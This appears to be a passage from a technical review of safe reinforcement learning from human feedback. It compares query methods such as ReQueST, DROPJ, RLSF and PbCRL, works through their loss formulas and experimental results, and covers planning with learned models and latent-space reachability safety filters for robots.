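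A more serious limitation is that the driver has to anticipate the dangers, whereas the problem described at the start assumes only that a person can recognise them. Someone who knows that grass and potholes are unsafe will demonstrate both. They are less likely to demonstrate a danger that they would recognise on sight but have never considered. An optimiser doesn't need a person to anticipate the dangers, so it can find situations that surprise the person judging them, although its reach in Car Racing was limited.

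The drives also take place before the reward model exists, so they cannot target its mistakes. If the finished model assigns a high reward to an odd manoeuvre that the driver never tried, no query will show it. ReQueST looks for such errors by searching for behaviour with high predicted reward. The search also lets the person inspect what the model has learned and decide when to stop answering queries.

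Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by training a first reward model on human drives, then running one or a few rounds of optimisation to cover what the driver missed. This seems the most sensible use of both, but they did not test it, so its benefit for safety is unknown. At their measured speed, four optimised clips would take about 13 minutes to compute.

### Choosing the format and the scene

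ReQueST and DROPJ each use only one kind of question. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that chooses the format of its questions as well as the states to ask about. The robot already knows its task but not its harmful side effects. It might know the way to a goal but not that breaking a vase on a hard floor is worse than on a carpet. It can ask the person to approve an action, rate its severity, correct it, rank two actions or demonstrate a safe one. It can also track the person's gaze.

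The method groups similar states into clusters and asks about some from each. It then samples more heavily from clusters where the answers differed most from the robot's previous predictions. To choose a format f, it maximises

ψ(f) / (V(f) × C(f)) + √(log t / (n(f) + ε))

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person will answer in that format, and C(f) is the time or effort an answer takes. V(f) is the average divergence between the person's answers and the robot's predictions after retraining. Anand and Saisubramanian call V(f) an information gain, but the formula divides by it, so the method favours formats from which the robot has learned to predict the person's answers. The second term favours formats that the robot has rarely used. In this term, n(f) counts the past uses, t is the current round and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

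In four simulated tasks, the method avoided side effects as well as or better than the alternatives. Corrections were the most efficient single feedback format, but they require constant supervision. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task but after them in the vase task, so a fixed schedule would have suited only one task.

Applying this to camera images would take more work because two camera frames are almost never identical, whereas the vase task has only three distinct combinations of the features used for clustering. Anand and Saisubramanian also assume that answers are immediate and accurate and that the robot knows each format's cost in advance. They leave continuous settings and tests with real people to future work.

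Other recent methods choose the environment for the behaviour. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) presents CRED, which samples several reward functions that fit the person's answers so far. It generates trajectories as if each function in turn were the true one, and asks the person to rank them. It also designs new environments in which the answers would reveal more. CRED improved reward learning in a grid world and in navigation on real street maps. A later version, *CRED* (2026), formalises environment design as choosing a sequence of environment settings, each with its own transition dynamics.

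Changing the scene could expose dangers that the original environment rarely produces, such as a sharp bend right after a pothole. But this requires a simulator whose scenes the program can change. ReQueST and DROPJ learn their simulators from recordings, so a scene unlike those recordings may look convincing but behave wrongly.

Some newer methods reduce the number of questions without making learning safer. The agent in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finishes an episode and then asks only about the state-action pairs where it was most uncertain. In a real environment, it would already have taken any unsafe actions by then.

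The realism term in ReQueST's objective uses the world model's own likelihood, so it counts the model's confident errors as realistic. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) shows how human answers can make such an error worse. Suppose one imagined agent reaches its goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while another takes seven steps to go around it. A person judging task performance may prefer the shortcut and so reward the agent for exploiting the error.

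RENEW instead asks which of two imagined trajectories is more physically realistic, and uses the answers to correct the world model. The predicted probability that the person picks trajectory A over trajectory B is

1 / (1 + exp(log p(B) − log p(A)))

where p is the likelihood under the world model. Training on the answers therefore raises the likelihood of the trajectories people find realistic. To save questions, RENEW starts more of its imagined trajectories in states where an ensemble of world models disagrees.

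With 1,600 answers, RENEW raised the accuracy of predicted transitions in a 10 × 10 maze from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the starting states were chosen evenly. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, RENEW improved the world model, while choosing starting states evenly made it worse. A program supplied the answers in these tests, and the environments were small and simple.

Realism questions are an inefficient substitute for recordings. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained world models from scratch without the targeted selection, they needed about a million answers to match the accuracy that 1,000 recorded transitions provided. Recording more real behaviour is the better way to improve the world model when it can be done safely, so realism questions are more useful when the missing recordings would be dangerous to make.

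## Turning human answers into a reward or a cost

After a person judges a clip, the method must convert the answer into a number that the agent can act on. The type of question limits what that number can represent. A label or a drawn curve gives each step its own target, while a choice between two clips constrains only the difference between their total rewards or costs.

### Labels for single steps

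ReQueST asks whether each step is good, neutral or unsafe. The usual loss for a classifier trained on such labels is cross-entropy, which adds up the following over all labelled steps:

loss = −ln p(the person's label)

If the network assigns "unsafe" a probability of 0.2 on a step that the person called unsafe, the loss is 1.6. The loss falls to 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. The reward is then calculated from these probabilities and the labels' fixed values.

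Each label refers to one step, so there is no need to infer which part of a clip the person disliked. But the labels don't record how bad a step is. In Car Racing, a car with one wheel on the kerb and a car far out on the grass both get −1.

Labels also work badly when the event that matters is rare. When Rahtz and colleagues used labels in the 3D arena, so few random clips showed an apple being eaten that the resulting agent could barely eat one apple consistently. The agent trained on drawn curves consistently ate two. Labels suit Car Racing better, because a car that makes any progress keeps reaching new patches of road.

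### Curves drawn over a clip

In a *reward sketch*, the person draws a curve over a 50-frame clip with the mouse, and the height of the curve is the reward at each moment. Rahtz and colleagues gave their contractors a scale from −10 to 10:

- 0 if no apple is in view
- 2.5 for a distant apple, rising to 10 for one very close by
- −10 as soon as the agent gets too close to an edge or block, even if an apple is near too.

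Contractors were not to use heights between −10 and 0, so danger was all or nothing while progress was gradual. After rescaling the heights to run from −1 to 1, the researchers trained the reward model r̂ on the squared error for each predicted image o:

loss = (r̂(o) − sketched value)²

Most frames show neither an apple nor a hazard at close range, so the network could do well by ignoring both. To prevent this, the researchers filled 40% of each training batch with frames near an apple and 30% with frames near a hazard.

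Gradual rewards fixed the shortage of examples but created another problem. The reward peaks beside an apple and drops to zero once the agent has eaten it, so the best policy would be to stand next to the apple forever. To prevent this, Rahtz and colleagues hand-coded a bonus of 100 points, which the agent received whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes collected the bonus repeatedly by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

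The sketches therefore supplied only part of the reward. The baselines lacked this bonus, so the gap between two apples and one may not be due only to using sketches instead of labels.

Telling contractors to draw 0 when a clip became too blurry to interpret is also questionable for safety. Drawing 0 is sensible for someone who can't see what is happening, but it teaches the reward model that an unreadable scene is better than a clearly visible edge.

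### Choices between two clips

Drawing consistent heights is hard, and choosing the better of two clips is easier. Kazantzidis and colleagues show the person two 20-step segments from the drives in the world model. The reward model r̂ assigns a reward to each step, and the sum over a segment is its predicted return, R̂₀ for the first and R̂₁ for the second. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, converts the difference Δ = R̂₀ − R̂₁ into a probability:

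P(first preferred) = exp(R̂₀) / (exp(R̂₀) + exp(R̂₁)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

The person's answer becomes a label μ, which is 1 for the first segment, 0 for the second and 0.5 for a tie. The loss is

loss = −μ ln P − (1 − μ) ln(1 − P)

The network infers from the choices how much a new patch of road is worth compared with a step on the grass, so nobody has to set these relative values in advance. However, it also has to infer which of the 20 steps determined the choice. Comparisons also don't fix the zero point of the reward, because adding 5 to the reward of every step changes both totals equally and leaves Δ the same. This makes no difference to an agent choosing between plans of equal length, but it means that the agent cannot learn from comparisons alone where "safe" ends and "unsafe" begins.

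### Choices with a safety reason

DROPJ adds a reason to each choice. The idea comes from JPAL, the team's earlier method for live questions, but in DROPJ the person judges imagined segments. They first say whether each segment is safe, then give a preference only if both are. The answers determine μ through two weights, w_s for safety and w_def for any other ("default") reason. The last column uses the paper's main setting, w_s = 1 and w_def = 0.75.

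| First segment safe? | Second segment safe? | Preference | Label μ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Not asked | w_s | 1 |
| No | Yes | Not asked | 1 − w_s | 0 |
| No | No | Not asked | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | First | w_def | 0.75 |
| Yes | Yes | Tie | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | Second | 1 − w_def | 0.25 |

In one of the paper's examples, the car barely moves in the first clip and safely takes a bend in the second. A plain preference for the second clip gives μ = 0, while DROPJ records 0.25 because safety was not the reason for the preference. Two unsafe clips always tie, so briefly touching the grass counts the same as a long stretch on it.

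To see what the network learns from a label, differentiate the loss with respect to Δ. The result is P − μ, so the loss is lowest when P = μ. Solving for Δ gives

Δ = ln(μ / (1 − μ))

For a label of 0.75, the loss is therefore lowest when the preferred segment's predicted return is ln 3, or about 1.10, higher than the other segment's. The best gap is 2.20 for a label of 0.9 and 3.89 for a label of 0.98. For a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap Δ grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

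DROPJ's extra safety comes from capping what the car can gain by driving faster. With w_s = 1, the label for preferring a safe segment to an unsafe one is μ = 1, the same as under plain preferences if the person always chose the safe segment. The justification therefore leaves the incentive to be safe unchanged and only lowers the other labels, from 1 to 0.75.

### Does the model put safety first?

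Kazantzidis and colleagues state a theorem that reward models trained with safety justifications prioritise safe behaviour over other objectives if w_s > w_def > 0.5. They observe in the proof that safety labels lie further from 0.5 and so produce larger gradients, which push the network harder to fit them.

At the start of training, safety pairs have a larger gradient than performance pairs. When the network predicts a tie, P is 0.5, and the gradient has a size of 0.5 for a safety pair, which has a label of 1, and 0.25 for a performance pair, which has a label of 0.75. The difference shrinks as training proceeds. Once the gap for a safety pair reaches 1.10, its gradient is also 0.25, the same as for a performance pair the network has not yet begun to fit.

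A larger reward gap for each safety pair also doesn't give safety strict priority, because rewards add up. Suppose w_s is 0.98 and w_def is 0.75. Crossing the grass lowers the total reward by about 3.89, and each later segment in which the car is further ahead raises it by about 1.10. Four such segments add 4.40, so an agent that plans far enough ahead gets a higher total reward by taking the short cut. With w_s = 1 the ideal gap is infinite, but training stops at a finite gap that the designer did not choose.

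The team's experiment with different weights is a good test of the theorem's condition. Each cell gives the share of steps on grass or kerb, then the mean return. The gap each weight requires is in brackets.

| | w_s = 0.6 (0.41) | w_s = 0.75 (1.10) | w_s = 0.9 (2.20) | w_s = 1 (no limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_def = 0.6 (0.41) | 47.5%, 446 | 21.4%, 1,082 | 13.1%, 1,272 | 0.2%, 1,986 |
| w_def = 0.75 (1.10) | 50.9%, −235 | 19.2%, 1,014 | 11.7%, 1,332 | 0.0%, 2,097 |
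| w_def = 0.9 (2.20) | 56.7%, −365 | 53.6%, −173 | 21.7%, 1,095 | 1.1%, 2,034 |
| w_def = 1 (no limit) | 76.5%, −658 | 78.8%, −689 | 19.2%, 547 | 6.3%, 2,423 |

Satisfying the theorem's condition is not enough to produce safe driving. With weights of 0.75 for safety and 0.6 for other reasons, which satisfy the condition, the car spent 21.4% of its steps off the road. Setting both weights to 1 violates the condition and is the same as using plain preferences with ties, but the car then spent 6.3% of its steps off the road.

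The right-hand column supports the setting that Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend. Lowering w_def from 1 to 0.75 eliminated the remaining driving on grass and reduced the return by about 13%. The theorem doesn't explain why w_s has to be so close to 1. If the network matched every gap exactly, only the ratio between the gaps would matter, since multiplying all rewards by the same number does not change which plan is best. w_s probably has to be close to 1 because the network's prediction errors swamp small gaps.

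In Obstacle Car Racing, each kind of danger has its own weight, and μ comes from the most serious one that applies. Small changes to these weights had large effects. For example, reducing the weights for potholes and cars from 1 to 0.98 made the car avoid grass almost completely but hit more potholes and cars. This is less surprising given the formula, where the reduction replaces an infinite gap with one of 3.89.

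The dangers also interact. When the team lowered only the weight for cars, the agent hit more potholes as well, because collisions pushed it into them. With cars on the road, setting w_def to 0.75 also no longer gave a clear gain. The agent hit fewer cars but drove over more grass and potholes than with all weights at 1. Kazantzidis and colleagues explain that the default preferences now contain safety information too, since people dislike clips in which the agent heads for an obstacle it has not yet reached.

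### What a minute of answers buys

Kazantzidis and colleagues timed the people who answered. The table shows the average times and the number of answers used for each method's best model. DROS and ReQueST use step labels, DROP uses plain preferences, and DROPe also allows ties.

| Method | One answer covers | Seconds per answer | Answers | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | One step | 1.66 | 3,675 | 102 |
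| DROS | One step | 1.66 | 2,205 | 61 |
| DROP | Two segments | 7.09 | 500 | 59 |
| DROPe | Two segments | 7.36 | 500 | 62 |
| DROPJ | Two segments and a reason | 7.88 | 500 | 66 |

Kazantzidis and colleagues give two label counts for ReQueST in the same paper, 3,675 and 2,205, and base their estimate of 145 minutes of computing time on the second. The counts may follow different criteria, because 3,675 belongs to the model they judged best on return and grass driving together, while 2,205 is for the model with the highest return. They do not comment on the difference, and 2,205 is also the count for DROS, so its use for ReQueST may be a mistake. The extended version of the paper gives 75 clips for ReQueST's best model, which at 49 labels per clip makes 3,675.

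Step labels can carry more raw information per minute than DROPJ answers. Each step label is one of three options, so it carries at most 1.6 bits, and a person can give 36 labels a minute, for a maximum of about 57 bits. Each DROPJ answer leads to one of five values of μ, so it carries at most 2.3 bits, for a maximum of about 18 bits a minute.

In practice, preferences were more efficient than step labels. After 20 minutes of answers, all three preference methods earned a considerably higher return than DROS, which took its clips from the same kind of human driving. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so most step labels repeat the information in the previous one. Labelling one 50-step clip takes about 81 seconds. In that time, a person can answer ten DROPJ queries, which show 20 different segments.

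The reasons people gave improved safety more than their comparisons did. Plain preferences raised the return but did little to reduce grass driving, whereas DROPJ reduced it to a minimum after about 300 answers, or 39 minutes. Giving a reason took half a second longer per answer than DROPe. The best DROPe and DROPJ models differed in grass driving (p = 0.02), and DROPe had the significantly higher return.

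Sketches are harder to place on this scale. Rahtz and colleagues put the time at about 90 seconds per sketch, but their totals work out to 58 seconds each for 500 sketches in eight hours and 36 seconds each for 200 in two hours. Both rounds come to about 1.4 seconds per reward value, close to the time for a step label in Car Racing, and each value gives a degree as well as a direction. These times exclude corrections, which the researchers made by repeatedly training a small model, checking the sketches it fitted worst and fixing any mistakes.

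### Learning a cost from safe and unsafe segments

All of these formats produce a single reward. The alternative is to learn a separate cost function and limit the cost, as in a CMDP.

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) assumes that the reward is known and only the cost is unknown. A designer can easily reward a car for a short journey time, for example, but would struggle to list every kind of risky overtaking. The paper's algorithm, RLSF, alternates between letting the agent act and asking an evaluator about some of the resulting trajectories. The evaluator labels a segment of a trajectory unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step.

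A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so its probability of being safe is the product of the probabilities for the steps. This is difficult to train on. If every step of a 500-step segment is safe with probability 0.99, the product is below 0.01, and Chirra and colleagues found that the gradients quickly vanished or exploded. They instead give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier. With enough data, its estimate for a step is

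p(safe) = appearances in safe segments / all appearances

and the cost is 1 wherever this falls below one half.

Suppose a car passes the same stretch of road in 100 segments and slides onto the grass at the next bend in 60 of them. The grass never appears in a safe segment, so its estimate is correctly 0. The stretch of road is harmless, but only 40 of its 100 segments are safe, so its estimate is 0.4 and the algorithm wrongly marks it as unsafe too. The algorithm's only errors are safe states marked as unsafe, and Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the limit on the learned cost is also within the limit on the true cost. The proof assumes correct answers and data on every state. With camera images, the network would have to generalise and could then mark unsafe states as safe.

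To limit feedback requests, RLSF queries the evaluator about a trajectory only if it contains enough states unlike those the evaluator has already seen. With about the same number of queries, this worked better than choosing trajectories at random or by the classifier's uncertainty. Queries became less frequent as the agent settled into familiar behaviour.

In a task where a simulated robot must circle within a boundary, RLSF needed about 890 judgements of whole 500-step episodes. The robot was out of bounds for 1.9% of its steps, compared with 0.4% in the best run of a standard method that knew the true cost. In a task with small obstacles, contact was too brief for judgements of whole episodes to work, so the evaluator had to label every step. RLSF then achieved a return of 24.7, close to the 26.2 of the method that knew the cost, and both stayed within the limit. But it used 7,892 trajectories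 of 1,000 steps, or almost 7.9 million labels. A person taking 1.66 seconds per label would need about 3,600 hours.

The agent in RLSF also learns by acting in the environment. Chirra and colleagues suspect that if the estimated cost of an area is too high, the error can persist because the agent avoids the area and gets no feedback there. If the estimate is too low, the agent enters the area and feedback corrects it. Each such correction could be a safety violation outside a simulator but would be harmless inside a world model, so RLSF's learning rule would suit ReQueST's setting better than the rest of its procedure does.

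### Getting the size of a cost right

Enforcing a limit on average cost takes more than ranking trajectories correctly. Suppose nine trajectories have a true cost of 0 and a tenth has a cost of 300. The average is 30, which breaks a limit of 25. A model trained on comparisons might give the nine a cost of −1 and the tenth a cost of 5, with 0 as the limit. The model ranks all ten correctly and puts each on the right side of the limit, but its average is −0.4, so the policy appears safe.

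Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that this is a general weakness of the Bradley-Terry model, because accidents tend to set off further accidents and a few trajectories become extremely costly. Their method, PbCRL, learns a cost Ĉ for each trajectory from comparisons and from a safe-or-unsafe label, which supplies the zero point that comparisons lack. With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the loss for the safety label is

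safe trajectory: −ln σ(−Ĉ)

unsafe trajectory: −ln σ(Ĉ − δ)

The constant δ is the *dead zone*. Raising δ from 0 to 1 increases the loss on an unsafe trajectory with a predicted cost of 1 from 0.31 to 0.69, so training pushes the predicted cost higher. An additional term rewards variation among the predicted costs, since a policy learns little from costs that are nearly equal.

Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives the learned costs a heavier upper tail. The proof treats each trajectory's cost as freely adjustable and considers only the safety loss, so it doesn't establish how much heavier the tail becomes, which depends on δ. In their tests, a δ of 1 worked well, while 2 made the agent too cautious. Later in training, the algorithm adjusts δ until the share of trajectories it predicts to be unsafe matches the share the evaluator labels unsafe.

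In a navigation task with a cost limit of 20, PbCRL reached an average cost of 18.5 and a return of 23.4. Training with a standard Bradley-Terry cost gave a slightly higher return of 24.3, but its average cost of 27.0 exceeded the limit. In a harder task with a limit of 40, the cost was 37.5 with PbCRL and 50.8 with Bradley-Terry. These results support the diagnosis, at least where a few trajectories dominate the average.

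The comparison with RLSF is less informative. Li and colleagues describe RLSF as a Bradley-Terry method, although it classifies segments rather than comparing them. They report that it achieved a return of only 5.8 on the navigation task, which they attribute to long segments causing it to overestimate costs. Chirra and colleagues had reported 24.7 on a similar task, with a looser limit and a label for every step. All methods in Li and colleagues' test had the same budget of 20,000 queries, so the result mainly shows that RLSF cannot handle small obstacles on that budget.

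### Training the policy without a reward or cost

Errors in a learned reward and a learned cost can build up over a long task. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, therefore skip both models. Their method, PreSa, trains a policy π directly on recorded segments. For each pair, a person says which segment does the task better and whether each one is safe. PreSa scores a segment by how much more likely its actions are under π than under a reference policy π_ref that imitates the recordings:

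score = β × sum over steps of γᵗ ln(π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ))

Here β is a scaling constant and γ the discount factor. A similar score replaces the predicted return in the preference loss. For safety, the method compares each segment's score with the average score:

P(safety label correct) = σ(y × (score − average score))

where y is 1 for a safe segment and −1 for an unsafe one. Training minimises the preference loss while keeping the average of this probability above a chosen level, with a multiplier that rises whenever the average is too low. The policy thus learns to make the actions in safe segments more likely and those in unsafe segments less likely. As in RLSF, the harmless steps of an unsafe segment share the blame.

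On tasks from the SafetyGym benchmark, PreSa had an average normalised cost of 0.78, where 1 is the limit. An adapted version of Safe RLHF, a method from language-model training that learns separate reward and cost models, had an average of 1.50 with about the same reward. PreSa still exceeded the limit on some tasks, with a cost of 1.87 on a task in which a car has to press buttons. Safety can be adjusted through the required level. Raising it from 0.55 to 0.95 lowered the cost on a drone task from 2.21 to 0.72 and the reward only from 0.60 to 0.54.

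The three methods differ in how safely they obtain their data, and only PreSa's control experiments involved human answers.

| | RLSF | PbCRL | PreSa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback per benchmark task | About 650 to 7,900 trajectories | 20,000 queries about trajectories | 10,000 pairs of segments |
| Source of the answers | A script that knows the true cost | A script that knows the true cost | A script, and people for two driving tasks |
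| Behaviour judged | The agent's own trials during training | Recordings for 18,000 queries, the agent's own trials for 2,000 | Recordings only |

PbCRL's recordings came from an agent that had trained with the true cost, which an agent facing unknown dangers would not have. RLSF and PbCRL learned control from readings such as positions, speeds and distances to obstacles, so neither had to find the danger in an image. PreSa avoids new trials, but it produces no reward or cost that a planner could use to compare imagined futures.

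### One reward or a separate constraint

Chirra and colleagues argue for keeping cost and reward separate so that more than one agent can use the same cost. They learned a cost with one simulated robot, leaving out the inputs that described its body, and used it to train a robot of a different shape. The second robot kept to the limits about as well as it did when trained with the true cost, but its return was somewhat lower. A single reward that combined safety with a particular robot's speed would be harder to reuse.

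They also argue that penalties inside a reward can still lead to unsafe behaviour. In their driving simulator, the reward deducted 100 points for a collision and 1 for leaving the road, yet an agent that maximised it committed far more violations than one with a separate cost. But the cost also covered speeding and driving too close to other cars, which the reward did not penalise, so the experiment doesn't show that a reward with all the same penalties would have failed.

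In principle, the two designs are closer than they look, because a single reward can include the same penalty that a Lagrangian method subtracts. With a separate cost, the stated limit determines the size of the penalty, while in DROPJ it depends on the person's answers, the weights and the length of training. A stated limit is easier to check, but someone has to supply it. RLSF assumes that the limit is known, and PbCRL infers it from the safety labels. A limit on the average cost still permits occasional violations.

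Flexibility is a weaker argument for separating cost from reward than it seems, because a designer who wants a more cautious DROPJ agent can change the weights and retrain the reward model on the same answers. Kazantzidis and colleagues tried 16 combinations of weights this way.

Much of the disagreement conflates whether to ask about safety separately with whether to store the answer separately. DROPJ collects safety answers separately but stores everything in one reward. The comparison of DROPJ with DROPe favours asking separately, and so does a study by Gong and colleagues. They collected human answers for two simulated driving tasks, including a "general preference" that weighed task and safety together. A policy trained only on the general preferences behaved safely 77% of the time, compared with 85% for PreSa, which used separate answers. They evaluated each method on ten trajectories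 with three random seeds, so the gap may amount to a few drives.

There is less evidence on whether to store the answers in a single reward or in a separate reward and cost. In the same experiment, Safe RLHF, which uses separate reward and cost models, was safe only 63% of the time, less than the policy trained on general preferences. This is evidence against separate models being safer in themselves, but the methods also trained their policies differently. A fair test would change only how the answers are stored. DROPJ's answers already label every segment safe or unsafe, so a second network could learn a cost from them, much like a failure classifier on the world model's latent states. The same planner could then run with either a single reward or a reward and a limit on the cost. None of these teams made that comparison.

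## Acting safely with the learned models

A world model predicts what will happen and a reward model scores it, but the agent still needs a way to choose actions. One option is to train a policy inside the world model and transfer it to the real environment. The other, which Kazantzidis and colleagues prefer, is to plan with the two models during deployment.

### Planning by simulation

Model predictive control (MPC) simulates many action sequences, carries out the start of the best one and plans again. In the 3D arena of Rahtz and colleagues, it works like this:

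1. The encoder turns all the camera images so far into one latent state.
2. The program generates 128 random action sequences, each 100 steps long. Every sequence turns left or right for a random number of steps and then moves forward for the rest.
3. For each sequence, the world model predicts the next 100 latent states and decodes them into images.
4. The reward model scores every image, and the program adds up the scores and any bonuses for eating apples.
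5. The agent carries out the first 50 actions of the sequence with the highest total.
6. The program takes in the new camera images and returns to step 1.

The total for a sequence is

r̂₁ + 0.99 r̂₂ + 0.99² r̂₃ + … + 0.99⁹⁹ r̂₁₀₀

so the last step counts 37% as much as the first.

Planning this way needs no training beyond the two models, but it is slow. With 50 processors on separate machines, a 900-step episode that lasts 15 seconds at normal speed took about 15 minutes. Each episode contains 18 plans, so each plan took about 50 seconds. This is workable in a simulation that can pause during planning, but it would be too slow for a moving car.

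Carrying out 50 actions per plan saves computation, but the agent then moves for almost a second without using its camera. If the world model's estimate of the distance to an edge is wrong, the agent cannot correct its course until the next plan. Reddy and colleagues' planner replans after every action, which lets the agent correct such errors sooner but requires 50 times as many plans for the same number of steps.

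The random sequences also never stop or back away, so an agent facing an edge can only turn on the spot or walk forward. Reddy and colleagues search more flexibly by using gradients to improve the actions, looking 50 steps ahead in Car Racing and 500 in the navigation task. Rahtz and colleagues could not plan this way because their apple bonus switches on abruptly, which provides no gradient.

The planner of Reddy and colleagues scores the average predicted state, so a plan can score well despite a small chance of an accident. Suppose a fast car has a 10% chance of sliding two metres sideways onto the grass. The slide shifts its average predicted position by only 20 centimetres. If that position is still on the road, the planner does not penalise the plan for the possible slide.

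Planning lets people inspect the plans the agent rejected. When one agent turned away from an apple in plain view, Rahtz and colleagues found that the planner had simulated walking to the apple, but the reward model had not responded to it. The same check could show whether an agent avoided a danger by luck or because the plans leading to it scored badly.

### What a penalty allows

MPC compares totals, so it will accept an unsafe step if the rest of the plan earns enough. With the Car Racing values, a plan that reaches one new patch of road and spends five steps on the grass scores

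10 + 5 × (−1) = 5

Standing still scores 0, so the planner would rather leave the road. With the values from the navigation task, one good step and five unsafe ones score

1 + 5 × (−10) = −49

and the planner would rather stand still.

The navigation values still don't forbid the trap. Every step in the goal region earns a point, so 51 such steps outweigh five in the trap, and a 500-step plan has room for both. The agent avoids the trap because going around it adds few steps. A path around half the edge of a circle is 57% longer than a path straight through the middle, so the shortcut saves about 0.6 steps for each step in the trap, while each step in the trap loses 10 points. If the trap were a long wall with a distant gap, the same penalty might not be enough.

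A large enough penalty would rule out such trades within the planning horizon. In Car Racing, a 50-step plan can earn at most about 500 points, so a penalty of 500 would make any plan with a step that is certain to be unsafe worse than standing still. But the reward model multiplies the penalty by its estimated probability that the step is unsafe. If it gave ordinary road a 2% chance of being unsafe, each step there would lose 10 points, as much as a new patch of road earns, and the car might never move. Large penalties can also disrupt learning. When Rahtz and colleagues trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent for comparison, it learned with a penalty of 1 for falling off the edge but failed to converge with penalties of 5 or 10.

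Contractors were told to put safety ahead of apples, but the planner's scoring conflicted with that instruction. A sketch could subtract at most 1 point per step, while an apple earned a bonus of 100. A bonus at step 50 is worth 61 points after discounting, so a plan would have to spend more than 90 steps at the lowest reward to cancel it. This matters little when the apples are far from the edge, but it matters more in the arena with blocks, where the blocks can stand between the agent and the apples.

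### Judging a plan by its worst moment

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis judges a trajectory by its worst moment, so later success cannot make up for a failure. It gives each state s a margin ℓ(s), which is positive if the state is safe and negative if it is a failure. Suppose a trajectory has margins of 1.0, 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0. Their sum is 2.3, which hides the failure at the third step, but their minimum is −0.2, which reveals it.

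The agent also needs to know whether it can still avoid a failure. The *safety value* V(s) is the best worst moment it can achieve from state s, and it satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(next state) }

The maximum is there because the agent picks its own actions, and the minimum preserves any failure along the way. If the agent has no choice of action in the example, the values follow by working backwards:

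| Step | Margin | Calculation | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | Stays at 1.0 afterwards | 1.0 |
| 3 | −0.2 | min(−0.2, 1.0) | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | min(0.5, −0.2) | −0.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | min(1.0, −0.2) | −0.2 |

The value is already negative at step 1, two steps before the failure. If the agent had another action at step 1 that led to a state with a value of 0.3, the value at step 1 would be min(1.0, max(−0.2, 0.3)) = 0.3, because the agent could avoid the failure. A negative value therefore means that the agent has already failed or that every action leads to failure.

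Reachability normally requires known dynamics and a formula for the margin. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces both with learned models. Its *latent safety filter* has four parts.

**A failure classifier.** A small network assigns a margin ℓ(z) to each latent state z. It learns from images labelled safe or failed:

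loss = average over safe images of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + average over failed images of max(0, δ + ℓ(z))

The loss is zero when every safe image has a margin of at least δ and every failed image has a margin of at most −δ. Because δ is positive, the network cannot reach zero loss by giving every image a margin of zero.

**A safety value.** A reinforcement learning algorithm approximates V inside the world model. In the car experiment, each simulated run started from a recorded image and lasted only 25 steps, so that the predictions did not drift too far from the recordings. To make the calculation converge, Nakamura and colleagues add a discount factor γ:

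V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(next z) }

If the world model is stochastic, the equation uses the average V over the possible next states. The discount γ has to be close to 1, or the filter will miss failures that are too far ahead. With γ = 0.9, the values in the example are −0.2 at step 3, −0.13 at step 2 and −0.02 at step 1. If the trajectory had started one step earlier, with a margin of 1.0, the value there would be +0.08, and the filter would miss the coming failure.

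A fallback policy picks the action that leads to the highest safety value. It learns this in the simulation, so nobody has to demonstrate how to recover from danger.

The robot follows a switching rule. Before it carries out an action from its ordinary policy, the world model predicts the next latent state. If V at that state exceeds a threshold ε, the robot carries out the action; otherwise, it uses the fallback policy. In theory ε could be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in the block simulation and 0.3 on a real robot to allow for errors and delays.

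The filter needs no information about the robot's task, so it can work with any policy or even a human operator. It is also much faster than the 3D planner because most of the calculation happens during training and each check needs only a one-step prediction. On the real robot, the filter ran 15 times a second.

### A car, three blocks and a bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around an obstacle. The task is simple enough to calculate exactly which states are doomed. The filter used images and the car's heading, and had an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 means no mistakes. A similar network that received the car's exact coordinates scored 0.987. The image-based filter wrongly accepted fewer doomed states (0.3% of all states, compared with 1.1%) but raised more false alarms. Its fallback policy avoided a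 collision from 240 of 250 starting states where a collision was avoidable.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against all contact would have been wrong. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the fall only at step 28.

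The table shows results from 50 attempts per method. SQRL is an earlier filter that estimates the risk of a future failure and intervenes when that risk exceeds a chosen limit.

| Method | Lifted safely | Knocked over a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

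The ordinary policy was trained with a penalty for knocking over a red block, but often knocked it over anyway. The latent safety filter almost halved these failures without stopping the robot from finishing its task, although the robot still knocked over the block in one attempt out of five.

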